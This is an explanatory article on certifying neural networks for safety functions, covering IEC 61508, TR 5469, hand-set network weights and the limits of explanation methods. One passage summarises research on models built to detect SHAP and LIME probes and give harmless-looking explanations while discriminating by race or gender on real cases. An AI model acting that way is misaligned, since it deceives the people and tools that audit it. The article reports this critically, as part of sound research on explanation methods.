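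Annex A makes a similar distinction for tools. It says that using certified tools throughout development will be hard, because developers typically rely on off-the-shelf software such as the training library TensorFlow. It describes TensorRT, which converts trained models for inference, as certified. Such a certificate can support the claim that the installed network matches the trained one, but it cannot show that training produced good weights.

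Annex A marks many techniques, including several forms of traceability, as applicable to AI. This does not contradict the problems described in the main text, because the annex is meant for Class I technology. A technique marked "applicable" may still be unsuitable for a network whose weights nobody has verified. The annex also marks stateless software design as inappropriate for AI without giving a reason, which is hard to follow because a simple image network with frozen weights keeps nothing from one frame to the next.

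One entry suggests a partial answer to the specification problem. It describes a requirement to detect all pedestrians as hard to define, since someone would have to list every case, including a person in a wheelchair. But existing standards for protective sensors define the detection of a person through measurable quantities, such as the number of pixels or samples that must return a value within a given tolerance. Developers can trace such a requirement to a sensor's output whatever software produces it, but they still cannot trace it to individual weights.

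### The 2010 standard's entry on AI

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" among its techniques for software architecture. Braband and Schäbe, of the train manufacturer Siemens Mobility and the certification company TÜV Rheinland, give its rating as "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4, and list no recommendation for SIL 1. Developers may still use a technique that is "not recommended", but they have to justify it to the assessor.

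The entry's scope is disputed. The standard's explanation describes AI that predicts faults, corrects them and supports maintenance, using rules that might come directly from the specification. A trained network is almost the opposite, because it has no such specification. Braband and Schäbe read the entry as covering control systems that become unpredictable because they change themselves in response to their own faults. In their view, a network that performs the control function from the start would be a feature of the design and fall outside the entry.

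The wording supports their reading, but a cautious assessor could reply that the rating is based on unpredictability and that the camera network is just as unpredictable. In practice, the developer gains little by winning this argument, because a network the entry doesn't cover must still meet the standard's other software requirements, including those on coding and traceability.

In *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety* (2022), KAN, a German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, found no usable information on AI in IEC 61508. It said that the revision then under way would not add any. The committee later changed its plans. TR 5469 does not settle the dispute and says only that the entry is under review.

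### Guidance and the route for Class II

TR 5469 is guidance and contains no requirements, so a manufacturer cannot claim conformity with it as it could with a standard. It can still matter in a dispute because, as Ladkin notes, courts and other organisations treat IEC documents as a sign of how the profession thinks things should be, whether or not they contain requirements.

For Class II, the guidance offers two approaches. Developers can try to extract knowledge that people can understand from the trained model, and in theory a complete explanation would move the model into Class I. TR 5469 describes this as the harder approach and devotes more space to the alternative, in which developers use evidence of how they built and tested the network to show indirectly that the risk is low enough. They can also add a separate monitor.

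The indirect approach covers acquiring data, training the model and producing outputs. For each stage, the developers decide which properties the system needs, choose methods for achieving them and set criteria for accepting the results. They use the hazard analysis to decide what the data must include. If a crouching worker is an identified risk, the data must include crouching workers in all reasonable variations of position, clothing and lighting, with enough images of each kind. Small changes that would not confuse a person should not change the network's output.

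An example in Annex B of TR 5469 resembles the robot stop. A driverless vehicle carries materials around a warehouse, and a neural network turns its camera images into a depth image, which gives the distance to each visible point. Conventional software converts the depth image into a three-dimensional view, checks it for a safety violation and stops the motor if it finds one. TR 5469 places the network at usage level A1 and in Class II.

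If the robot cell used this design instead of a network that scores images for "person in the zone", the limit of 1.2 metres would again be a constant that engineers can trace to the stopping time, and they could check the network's distances with a tape measure. The weights would still lack a justification, and bad weights could make a person at one metre appear to be three metres away. But "measure the distance to within five centimetres" is a far more precise requirement than "recognise a person".

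The example is less convincing as evidence that such a network deserves Class II. It lists six properties, including robustness and a specification that developers can write down, but works through only verifiability, at one stage, and says the same analysis applies to the others. The criteria include test plans, independently reviewed results and rules for when to stop testing, but no figures. A car example in the same annex gives more detail on labelling. Two people independently mark the lane boundaries in each image, and a third repeats the work for a random 10%. Both examples show how a developer could organise the evidence, but an assessor would still have to decide how much is enough for a given SIL.

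### Requirements in preparation

ISO and IEC plan to publish a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* says that a joint working group from the AI and functional-safety committees is writing it. ISO and IEC registered the requirements part as a project in May 2024, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence* lists it as a project for use alongside the applicable functional-safety standards. The comment period for the committee draft of Part 3, the examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute.

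The 2025 voting draft of IEC 61508 relies on a companion document, TS 22440, for Class II software. The scope of Part 1 mentions Class III only in a note, which says that developers can apply the concept of SILs to the hardware that runs software of any class. A SIL 3 computer may therefore run a Class III network, but this does not qualify the network for SIL 3. The corresponding passage in the draft of the software part is garbled. It names all three classes but does not make clear whether Classes II and III are covered.

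The revision is now close to publication. The final votes on Part 1 and the software part closed on 13 November 2026. In its summary of the changes to Part 1, IEC mentions AI only to clarify the scope. In the software part, IEC adds requirements for offline support tools, moves traceability into a table of activities that run through the whole software life cycle, and includes separate guidance on "data driven systems". That term may not mean machine learning, since a similar annex in IEC's 2025 draft dealt with conventional systems configured by application data.

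Both parts were still listed as in development after the vote, so the 2010 edition remains in force. If the new edition appears in early 2027 as expected, it could refer developers of Class II systems to an unfinished specification. For now, the manufacturer of the camera stop has to persuade an assessor under the 2010 edition, with TR 5469 as guidance.

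## What does a neural network with assigned weights look like, and what can it do?

If developers can justify hand-set parameters, they could in principle set a neural network's weights by hand too. The Self-Enforcing Network (SEN), from the CoBASC research group in Essen, comes close to this. *A requirements model for AI algorithms in functional safety-critical systems* (Klüver, Greisbach and colleagues, 2024) applies SEN to functional safety. Its co-authors include Michael Kindermann, who heads functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, and Bernd Püttmann, a senior assessor at the certification company TÜV Nord.

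### From expert values to weights

A SEN has an input layer and an output layer, with no layers between them. Each input is an attribute that people can name, such as wind speed at a certain point. Each output is a "reference type", an ideal example of one of the answers the network can give. Experts fill in a table, the semantic matrix, with a value for how strongly each attribute belongs to each reference type.

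The learning rule turns each value into one weight:

*w* = *c* × *v* × *cvf*

Here *v* is the expert's value and *c* is the learning rate, a constant for the whole network. The "cue validity factor", *cvf*, lets experts give some attributes more influence than others. Unlike ordinary training, this method uses no random numbers and usually needs only one learning step, so "learning" mostly means copying a table and scaling it.

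The network then adds up the contributions of all attributes to each reference type. For their safety model, Klüver and colleagues use this activation function:

*a* = Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ / (1 + |*w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ|)

If *c* = 0.1, *v* = 0.8 and *cvf* = 1, the weight is 0.08, and an input of 1 contributes 0.08/1.08, or about 0.074. The denominator keeps every contribution between −1 and 1, so one extreme input cannot overwhelm the rest. An assessor can reproduce every weight and output with the table and a calculator.

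The learning rate *c* determines how strongly the function compresses large contributions, and this can change the answer. Suppose all inputs and all cue validity factors are 1. Type A has a value of 1 for one attribute, type B has values of 0.5 and 0.4 for two others, and all remaining values are zero. With *c* = 0.1, A scores 0.091 and B scores 0.086. With *c* = 0.5, A scores 0.333 and B scores 0.367, so B wins. SEN developers have used both settings, so an assessor should ask why they chose a particular one, or whether the results depend on it.

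A SEN compares each new input with the reference types in two ways. The ranking picks the type with the highest activation, and the distance picks the type whose values lie closest to the input. The ranking can mislead because high values in the table raise the activation. For example, if a weak type has the values 0.3 and 0.3 and a strong type has 1 and 1, an input of 0.4 and 0.4 is six times closer to the weak type. The strong type still gets the higher activation. When the two methods disagree on new data, the SEN reports no conclusive result. A safety function could then go to its safe state.

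### A risk graph as a network

Klüver and colleagues demonstrate the method on the risk graph in ISO 13849-1, a standard for machine controls which grades safety functions by performance level (PL), from PL a (least demanding) to PL e (most demanding). Engineers find the required level by deciding whether the possible injury is slight (S1) or serious (S2), whether people are exposed to the hazard rarely (F1) or often (F2), and whether avoiding harm is possible (P1) or hardly possible (P2).

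The network has six attributes, one for each of these options, and a reference type for each path through the graph. The table contains a 1 where an option belongs to a path and a 0 elsewhere. The learning rate and all cue validity factors are 1, and the activation function is a plain sum, so the weights are identical to the table. For a hazard with serious injury, rare exposure and little chance of avoidance, the calculation looks like this:

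| Path | Required level | Activation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1, F1, P1 | PL a | 1 | 2.00 |
| S1, F1, P2 | PL b | 2 | 1.41 |
| S1, F2, P1 | PL b | 0 | 2.45 |
| S1, F2, P2 | PL c | 1 | 2.00 |
| S2, F1, P1 | PL c | 2 | 1.41 |
| **S2, F1, P2** | **PL d** | **3** | **0.00** |
| S2, F2, P1 | PL d | 1 | 2.00 |
| S2, F2, P2 | PL e | 2 | 1.41 |

The case comes from a study of an energy storage system. Engineers there had used SISTEMA, a program from the accident insurer DGUV, and had also arrived at PL d.

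An assessor could check every step of this calculation:

- For the inputs, the assessor asks whether the hazard analysis supports S2, F1 and P2. The network is no help here.
- The table has 48 cells, and the assessor can compare each one with the risk graph in the standard.
- The assessor can recalculate the weights and confirm that they match the table.
- There are only eight valid inputs, so the developer can test them all.

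Few trained networks could pass an examination like this, but the double check adds nothing to it. Every path and every valid input contains exactly three 1s, so the squared distance always equals 6 minus twice the activation, and the path with the highest activation is always the closest. If someone had typed PL c instead of PL d in the sixth row, the ranking and the distance would both have given the same wrong level.

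The network in this example also has an easier task than stopping the robot. It helps engineers decide how reliable a safety function has to be, but does not detect anyone or stop anything.

### Rating designs against 44 requirements

The main model in the paper estimates which SIL an AI design could reach. It has 44 attributes, including determinism, coding standards and the number of channels, and four reference types: SIL 1, SIL 2, SIL 3 and "not suitable". The researchers set the values from the standards, the literature and their own experience. A developer then enters how far a design meets each requirement.

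In the model, a conventional rule-based algorithm received a rating of SIL 3, and a simple deterministic network with explanations, much like a SEN, received SIL 2. A deep-learning network without explanations was rated unsuitable. For a deep-learning network with the beginnings of an explanation method, the distance indicated SIL 1, but the ranking indicated "not suitable".

These ratings largely reflect what the researchers put in, so they are not evidence that simple explainable networks (SENs) are safer. Following their strict reading of IEC 61508, the researchers gave deep learning a value of 0 in the SIL 3 reference type and SENs 0.4. They acknowledge that no broad group of experts chose or evaluated the requirements, so subjective influences are possible. They also do not compare the ratings with assessors' verdicts on real products.

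The SIL 2 result also exposes a flaw in the method. The researchers entered 0 for that design's hazard and risk analysis, meaning that nobody had done one. Developers derive the SIL from the hazard analysis, so a SIL claim makes no sense without it. But a SEN adds up contributions, so strengths elsewhere can make up for a missing essential requirement. With the model's settings, a fully met requirement with a cue validity factor of 0.5 contributes at most 0.05/1.05, or about 0.048, while the ideal SIL 3 design reaches a total of 2.68. Doubling the factor raises the contribution only to 0.091. An ordinary program could reject any SIL claim that lacks a hazard analysis with one line of code.

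The model's explanation component did reveal the gap. It uses Shapley values, which divide an output among the inputs. In a SEN, these values are the inputs' separate contributions, since the network only adds them up. The display compared the contributions with those of the ideal SIL 3 design and marked the missing hazard analysis in red.

Klüver and colleagues do not present assigned weights as a substitute for explanation. They give explainability twice the cue validity factor of the general requirements, and argue that black-box models without an explanatory component are unusable in safety-critical systems. Their own explanations are exact, because the parts add up to the activation. An assessor can use them to see how a value of 0.8 affected the result, but not why the expert chose that value.

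### Runways and mine hoists

At Frankfurt Airport, air traffic controllers choose between two operating directions, 07 for easterly winds and 25 for westerly winds. *Intrinsic Explainable Self-Enforcing Networks* (Zinkhan, Greisbach and colleagues, 2023) describes a SEN that recommends a direction. The German weather service calculates 20 versions of each forecast. The network receives 55 inputs from these, five headwind or tailwind values for each of 11 points along the approach and at the airport.

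Meteorologists, controllers and SEN developers built a reference type for each direction, drawing on controllers' earlier decisions. They gave the most distant points the lowest cue validity factors and the middle forecast value the highest. People therefore set the weights partly by summarizing data.

The paper goes through one night's forecasts and gives no overall accuracy rate. For 04:00 the network recommended direction 07, and the explanation showed that the wind on the runway itself counted against this choice. For 08:00 it recommended changing to direction 25. The ranking and the distance did not match at that hour, which Zinkhan and colleagues interpret as a sign of the coming change.

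The controllers chose direction 25 from the start of operations at 04:00. The winds would stay weak enough until 08:00 for aircraft to fly with a tailwind, and starting in direction 25 avoided a disruptive change during the day. The network could not take this into account because all of its inputs describe wind. This was harmless because the network only advises and a controller decides, but with an automatic safety function, no one would be there to consider factors missing from the table.

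The mining application is closer to functional safety. Klüver and colleagues describe a prototype that monitors the winding machine of a mine hoist. Two conventional control systems already read the safety-critical signals through two channels and compare them. The SEN has reference types for fault-free operation and adds a check that works on a different principle. If one of the SEN's values is wrong, the conventional systems still protect the hoist, so the weights need much less justification than in a network working alone. The researchers say they evaluate the SEN against the conventional methods, but they don't report how many faults it misses or how often it raises false alarms.

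### Where assigned weights stop helping

A SEN with a bad table gives the same bad answer every time, just as a conventional program with a wrong stopping time does. But an engineer can correct a stopping time by measuring it. A value of 0.8 for how strongly an attribute belongs to a type has no unit, and no measurement would show that it should have been 0.7. The 1s and 0s in the risk graph are justified because they copy a standard, but many of the values in the 44-requirement model can be traced only to the people who chose them. Developers could at least vary each value and report whether any result changes.

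Where the values are well justified, a network may not be needed. The risk graph was a table to begin with, and the network's answer is a row of that table. The formula for the loaded robot arm can also be written as a network with one unit:

*y* = *d* − 0.032*m* − 1.2

The arm may run only while *y* is positive. Engineers can justify all three numbers, but calling the formula a neural network adds nothing to it.

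A SEN's simplicity also limits what it can represent. Suppose a guard door has two switches that should always agree, and a function must report a fault when exactly one is closed. A SEN with one reference type for "fault" and one for "no fault" cannot do this. Its outputs add up separate contributions from each switch, so the total evidence for a fault across the two cases where the switches disagree must equal the total across the two cases where they agree. The first total would have to favour a fault and the second count against one, so they cannot be equal. The distance check fails in the same way because squared distances are also sums. The developers would need a reference type for each combination of switches. Ten switches have 1,024 combinations, and the result would again be a rule table.

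Unlike a rule table, a SEN makes graded comparisons. A wind forecast with 55 values will almost never match a stored example exactly, so a table of exact matches would usually return nothing. The SEN can still find the more similar reference type. This is useful for advice and monitoring, but a safety function would also need evidence that choosing the more similar type leads to the safe decision.

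Developers can also do the reverse and convert a trained network into rules. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) presents a method for building a decision tree that matches the network exactly. The trees are multivariate, so each branch can test a combination of inputs instead of a single one. For the camera network, a branch might compare a weighted sum of thousands of pixels with a threshold, a rule that an assessor could follow without having any reason to believe it was right.

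Perception is the hardest case for assigned weights. To build a SEN for the robot's camera, an expert would have to state how strongly the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels belongs to "person in the zone". No expert could answer this sensibly, because a person can stand anywhere in the picture and wear light or dark clothes. Lidar, which measures distances with laser beams in many directions, has a similar problem. From one distance, the system can detect that something is there, but not whether it is a person or a pallet. Standardised objects such as traffic signs are easier, since an ideal example of each one exists.

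A SEN could take its inputs from a trained network that extracts quantities such as height, speed and distance from the image. Experts might well be able to justify the weights they assign to these quantities. However, the trained network's own weights would remain unexplained. If that network misclassified a crouching worker as a pallet, the SEN would let the arm run, even though the SEN's own decision was fully traceable.

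Size is a problem even when every input has a meaning. Zinkhan and colleagues describe a newer version of the Frankfurt model that uses wind data from 2,500 square kilometres around the airport. For each prediction, it processes over nine million values instead of 55, an increase of more than 168,000 times. An expert who spent one second on each value would need more than 2,500 hours. The researchers accept that people can no longer build such a model without a computer's help in selecting the training data and validating the result. The weights may still be reproducible, but no one will have considered each of them.

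### Restricting weights without choosing them

Some designs limit what a model can represent and set its numbers by training. Learning classifier systems, for instance, learn a set of if-then rules, each of which applies in one region of the inputs. Guzman and colleagues compared two such systems, one with rectangular regions and one with ellipsoidal regions, with an ordinary neural network for helping pilots choose an alternate airport in an emergency. The ellipsoidal rules gave the best overall balance between predictive performance and transparency. That ranking depends on how one measures transparency, because a rectangular rule gives a plain range for each input, which is easier to read than an ellipsoid.

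Monotonic networks restrict the direction in which an input can affect the output. In the simplest form, training may use only weights that are zero or positive, and the function *f* in each unit must never decrease. Raising an input then cannot lower the weighted sums in any layer, so it cannot lower the output. The offsets can take any value.

Suppose such a network calculates the stop score for the robot arm from the load and how close the nearest person is. The score can never fall when the person comes closer or the load increases. According to mechanics, the danger never falls in these cases either, so engineers can justify the signs of all the weights even though their sizes come from training.

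This makes tests far more informative. The network has to stop the arm at any distance up to 1.2 + 0.032*m* metres, for loads *m* from 0 to 20 kilograms. The engineers test it with no load at the distance limit for one kilogram, with one kilogram at the limit for two, and so on up to 19 kilograms at the limit for 20. If the network stops the arm in these 20 tests, it must also do so for every other dangerous combination, because one of the tests has an equal or lighter load at an equal or greater distance. This still holds with rounding if the order of additions is fixed, since correct rounding never reverses the order of two numbers.

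A network that always stopped the arm would pass the same 20 tests, so the engineers would have to test separately for needless stops. The guarantee also requires inputs whose effect has a known direction, such as load and distance. Pixel brightness does not qualify, because a brighter pixel may mean that a person in a white shirt has arrived or that a person in dark overalls has left.

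## What can be found out about learned weights after training?

Nobody can assign the weights of the robot's camera network by hand, so engineers have to train it first and study it afterwards. They can explain its individual outputs or try to work out what its weights do.

### Dividing an output among the inputs

A feature attribution gives each input a share of the output. Many attribution methods build on Shapley values, which game theorists use to divide a payout among players. In most trained networks, unlike in a Self-Enforcing Network, the effect of one input depends on the others. The Shapley value of input *i* therefore averages its effect over every possible set *S* of the other inputs:

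*φ*(*i*) = Σ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

Here *n* is the number of inputs, |*S*| is the number of inputs in *S*, and *v*(*S*) is the model's output when the inputs in *S* have their actual values and all others have a baseline value, such as "off".

For example, an alarm might have two sensors, A and B, and output 1 when it trips and 0 otherwise. Both sensors are on, and in the baseline both are off. With two inputs, each set has a weight of one half, so A's share is ½[*v*(A) − *v*(none)] + ½[*v*(A, B) − *v*(B)].

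| Alarm | *v*(none) | *v*(A) | *v*(B) | *v*(A, B) | Share of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND: trips if both sensors are on | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 0.5 |
| OR: trips if at least one sensor is on | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.5 |

B also gets 0.5 in both designs, so an assessor who sees only the shares cannot tell which design an alarm uses. If sensor A breaks and stays off, the OR alarm still trips when B turns on, but the AND alarm never trips again. The assessor could identify the design in a single test by switching off one sensor and watching the alarm.

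The exact calculation is infeasible for images, because with 10,000 pixels there are about 10³⁰¹⁰ sets to average over for each pixel. SHAP, a widely used family of methods, therefore estimates the values, often from a sample of altered inputs. LIME, another common method, also alters the input many times. It then fits a linear formula to the network's outputs, giving most weight to the altered copies closest to the original, and uses the formula's coefficients as the shares.

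Developers usually display each pixel's share of the score as a heat map, which colours pixels by importance. Several methods calculate the map from gradients, which measure how much the score would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. Integrated Gradients moves in small steps from a baseline image to the actual one, averages each pixel's gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the difference in the pixel's brightness between the two images. The baseline is often all black, so for a pixel that is black in the camera image, the difference and therefore the share are zero whatever the weights are. The map would leave a worker's black overalls blank even if the network used them to recognise the worker.

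Even a correct heat map shows only where in the image the network responded, not what it responded to. Fresz, Göbels and colleagues point out in *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024) that a highlighted area may matter because of its shape or its texture. If the map highlights a worker's safety vest, the network may have responded to a human torso or to the reflective stripes. If it responded to the stripes, it could miss a worker without a vest. Concept-based explanations are meant to resolve this ambiguity by breaking the decision down into concepts that people can name, such as "striped".

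A counterfactual explanation states a change to the input that would change the result. Suppose the robot arm carries 10 kilograms, so its distance limit is 1.52 metres, and a person stands at 1.6 metres. One counterfactual is that the arm would have stopped if the person had stood 9 centimetres closer. Developers can confirm this by running the model on the changed input, so a counterfactual is easier to trust than a heat map. But it covers only one change, so unless the trained network is monotonic, it does not show whether the arm would also stop at 1.4 metres.

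ISO/IEC TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards text, describes heat maps as suitable for investigating unusual cases when debugging a model. It adds that a heat map explains an individual prediction, not how the model behaves on other inputs, and that explanations of black-box models are always incomplete.

### Do heat maps reflect the weights?

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the network computes. This is hard to test because, as *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) notes, nobody knows what the correct heat map looks like. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) instead compared the maps a method produces for a trained network and for one with random weights. The two networks compute different things, so a method that depends on the weights should produce different maps for them.

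The researchers took trained image networks, including a large photo classifier and small networks for clothing and handwritten digits, and replaced the weights with random numbers layer by layer, from the output back to the input. They compared the heat maps after each step. The maps from plain gradients changed, as did those from GradCAM, a method that works with one of the network's last layers instead of individual pixels. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced practically the same map however many layers were random. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, but the signs of the pixels' shares became unrelated to the original ones almost immediately.

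In another test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the false labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the handwritten digit. The researchers found such maps strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines without any training. In the robot cell, a map like this could trace a worker's outline convincingly even if the network had learned nothing about workers.

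Later work refined these findings. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the weight test and found that, for images, every method that left the gradients unmodified, including a variant of SHAP, reacted to random weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* found that the outcome also depends on the pictures. If a picture shows a single object, a method that only traces outlines will highlight the right object for almost any network. The paper used pictures with two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Guided Backpropagation now passed, because its maps highlighted the object that mattered to each network and differed clearly from those of a network with random weights.

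The robot's developers could copy this design with images of a worker next to a pallet, training one network to find workers and another to find pallets. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies the original two tests to networks that locate objects in a picture, which is also close to the robot's task.

A method that fails such a test is useless for finding faults in the weights, but passing doesn't show that the method is right, since even random noise would pass if a program calculated it from the weights.

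*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that several techniques other than heat maps, including some that intervene in the network to find causes, can also produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 brain-scanning study in which researchers showed a dead salmon pictures of people in social situations. Standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions shown, because it tested many small regions without correcting for chance matches.

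Meloux and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, test it against explicit alternatives and state its uncertainty. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, also call for measures of faithfulness and stability, and warn that explanations which mimic human reasoning can create a false sense of understanding. An assessor could follow both recommendations with little extra work by asking the developer to run the same explanation method on an untrained copy of the network.

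### Deceptive explanations and mathematical limits

SHAP and LIME alter the input, and the altered inputs are often unlike anything the model meets in use. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploited this to build models that deceive both methods. Each model has two parts:

*e*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) if *x* looks like real data, and *ψ*(*x*) otherwise

The researchers used records of 6,172 criminal defendants, 1,994 US communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. The function *f* decided purely by race or gender, and *ψ* used only harmless features. They trained a separate classifier on real and altered records to tell the two apart. The models still discriminated in real cases, but LIME and SHAP could produce harmless-looking explanations because they relied mostly on the outputs of *ψ*.

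The same weakness can lead a robot manufacturer to make honest mistakes. If SHAP replaces patches of a camera image with grey, the network scores images that no camera would produce, and SHAP uses those scores in its explanation. Researchers are still working on defences, such as *SHLIME* (2025). The practitioners Fresz and colleagues interviewed know of the criticism, but SHAP remains common because it is free and easy to use.

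Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit that needs no deception. It applies to methods with two properties, both of which SHAP and Integrated Gradients have:

- The method is complete, meaning that the shares add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline.
- The method is linear. If a model simply adds up a separate function of each input, each input's share depends only on its own function.

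Completeness ties the shares to a baseline that may be far from the situation of interest. Suppose a model has a single input, the distance to the nearest person, with a baseline of 10 metres. If the score is 0.1 at 10 metres and 0.9 at one metre, completeness fixes the share at one metre at 0.8. The share would be the same even if the score dropped to 0.3 at 0.8 metres and the arm started moving again, so an engineer cannot infer from it that the score keeps rising as people come closer.

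The theorem generalises this example. For model classes as flexible as typical neural networks, and for any two behaviours near the actual input, there are two models that behave in these two ways and have the same share. Anyone who tries to tell the behaviours apart from the shares alone therefore faces the limit

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where sensitivity is the worst-case probability of recognising a behaviour that is present and specificity that of correctly ruling it out. Tossing a coin achieves the same. The plain gradient escapes this limit, though only for very small changes to the input. Simple models offer limited protection. For curves of the form *ax*ⁿ − *x* with a random *a*, Bilodeau and colleagues proved under mild conditions that the sign of the share gives the wrong direction more than a quarter of the time.

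A worst-case theorem might not matter for the networks people train, so the researchers also ran experiments. For each of eight datasets, they trained ten networks and picked 20 test examples. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range to measure its true effect, then checked whether the attribution predicted that effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing at predicting whether a higher value raises the output and whether the output reacts to the feature at all. Gradients and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

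The image result counts less against heat maps than it seems to, because each feature was a single pixel. An assessor would ask about whole regions, such as the worker's legs, and a heat map may be right about a region even if it is wrong about individual pixels. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model many times. The robot's engineers can do this through ordinary testing, without an attribution method, by recording the score as a person approaches step by step.

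Retraining can also change an explanation. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) examines rankings of inputs by overall importance. If two inputs carry almost the same information, equally good models can rely on either one. The ranking must then change from model to model, be wrong for some models, or list the two inputs as tied. The paper gives a computer-checked proof of this and reports unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. For two interchangeable inputs, the order can flip in half of all retrainings. Averaging the SHAP values of at least 25 models brought the flip rate below 1%, but it meant reporting ties.

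Averaging the importance of inputs over several networks can hide a dependence that matters for a safety function. Suppose the robot arm has two force sensors that both measure the load, and the installed network relies almost entirely on the first. A fault in the first sensor is then far more dangerous than one in the second, and the assessor needs to know this. In an average over 25 networks, the sensors would appear equally important. A ranking for the installed network alone is more useful, but developers have to repeat it whenever they retrain.

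### Explanations that carry a guarantee

Some methods give proofs instead of estimates. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, describe logic-based explanations. Such an explanation is a set of inputs whose values guarantee the output, whatever values the other inputs take within a stated range. For the AND alarm with both sensors on, the explanation is "A and B are on". For the OR alarm, either "A is on" or "B is on" is enough. These explanations distinguish the two alarms, which the Shapley values could not do.

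There are usually many such sets, so developers use a cost function to choose one, for example the set with the fewest inputs. Kwiatkowska and Zhang call the result an optimal robust explanation.

In the robot cell, this method could expose a dangerous blind spot without a test image of the worker the network would miss. Suppose a proof shows that the left half of one camera image guarantees the result "no person in the zone", whatever the right half looks like. If a worker then walks in from the right and the left half stays the same, the network will still report that no one is there, and the arm will not stop.

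Finding an explanation can take a lot of computing time. A simple program starts with all 10,000 pixels fixed. It releases each pixel in turn and uses a proof tool to check whether the result could now change. If so, it fixes the pixel again. This takes 10,000 proofs for a single image, or almost seven days at one minute per proof. The resulting set contains no superfluous pixel, but a smaller set may exist, and finding the smallest can take far longer.

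Each proof can also be slow. In the worst case, a tool has to consider every combination of active and inactive units, the same exponential number that makes full test coverage impossible. Practical tools can often rule out most combinations at once, using methods that are also used to prove robustness. Kwiatkowska and Zhang still say certification takes a lot of computation, and they recommend it for safety-critical and security-critical uses. Fresz and colleagues note that such methods often work poorly on the networks used in real applications.

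Developers can make the explanation smaller by narrowing the range of the free pixels, but this weakens the guarantee. An explanation that must hold for any brightness of those pixels may have to include most of the picture. A small set of pixels may be enough if the free ones can change by only a few levels, but the proof then covers only images that look almost identical to the original.

### Rewriting a network as ordinary software

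If engineers extract a rule from the network and then discard the network, it no longer matters whether the rule is a faithful explanation of the network. TR 5469 mentions in clause 9.6, its note on explainable AI, that a person can sometimes extract knowledge from a model and reimplement it as traditional software.

One way to study a trained network is symbolic regression, which searches for a simple equation that matches the data or the network's outputs. Vinuesa and colleagues describe two approaches. Genetic programming combines basic operations such as addition and multiplication into larger and larger expressions. Sparse regression starts with a library of possible terms and keeps only the few that are needed.

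Suppose a network has learned to predict the robot arm's stopping time *t* from its load *m* and speed *v*. Symbolic regression might find that its outputs follow

*t* = 0.1 + *v*(20 + *m*)/100

At 2 metres per second, this is the earlier formula, 0.5 + 0.02*m*. Engineers can recognise every number in it. The sensor and logic take 0.1 seconds to react, the moving part of the empty arm has a mass of 20 kilograms, and the brakes apply 100 newtons. The engineers can measure all three and install the formula as one line of code. The network's weights then need no justification, because the network is no longer in the product. The formula doesn't have to match the network everywhere, since the engineers check it against the arm.

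A simple formula may be less accurate than the network. Vinuesa and colleagues accept lower accuracy in science and cite Kepler's elliptical orbits, which they describe as less accurate than Ptolemy's system but simpler and more general. A safety engineer must also ensure that the errors are on the safe side, for example by adding a margin to the calculated stopping time.

No such formula exists for recognising a person. Developers can still train a simpler model to imitate the camera network, which is called knowledge distillation. TR 5469 says that once a complex network has condensed its input into a few internal quantities, a linear model can often replace the rest of the network with negligible loss of performance. The linear part is easy to explain, unlike the weights that produce the internal quantities from the pixels.

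If the full network stays in the product and the simple model only explains it, every disagreement between them matters. If they agree on 99% of images and the camera delivers ten frames a second, they disagree about six times a minute, and those disagreements may include the images in which the network misses a worker. An exact conversion into a decision tree would remove the disagreements, but engineers would still have to justify the tree's rules.

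### Reading neurons and circuits

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the function of individual units (neurons) and of circuits, which are groups of connected neurons that carry out a task together. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* (2023) explains that researchers know the arithmetic of a trained network exactly but not why it leads to the behaviour they see, which makes it hard to certify that a model is safe.

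Many researchers thought individual neurons were the wrong thing to study, because one neuron can respond to unrelated concepts. Anthropic (2023) gave the example of a neuron in the image network Inception v1 that responds both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. A common explanation was that a network with too few neurons to give each concept its own stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. Researchers therefore trained a second model to separate the concepts and studied that model instead. An assessor then also has to consider how well the second model represents the first.

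Several pieces of work from autumn 2026 challenge the view that learned weights are unreadable. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that the confusing neurons in the late layers of Inception v1 came from flaws in the network's design, made worse by weak tools for studying it. When Cammarata changed the design but kept the size and training data, the share of last-layer neurons that people could easily interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader concepts, such as many kinds of car instead of one, but did not mix unrelated things.

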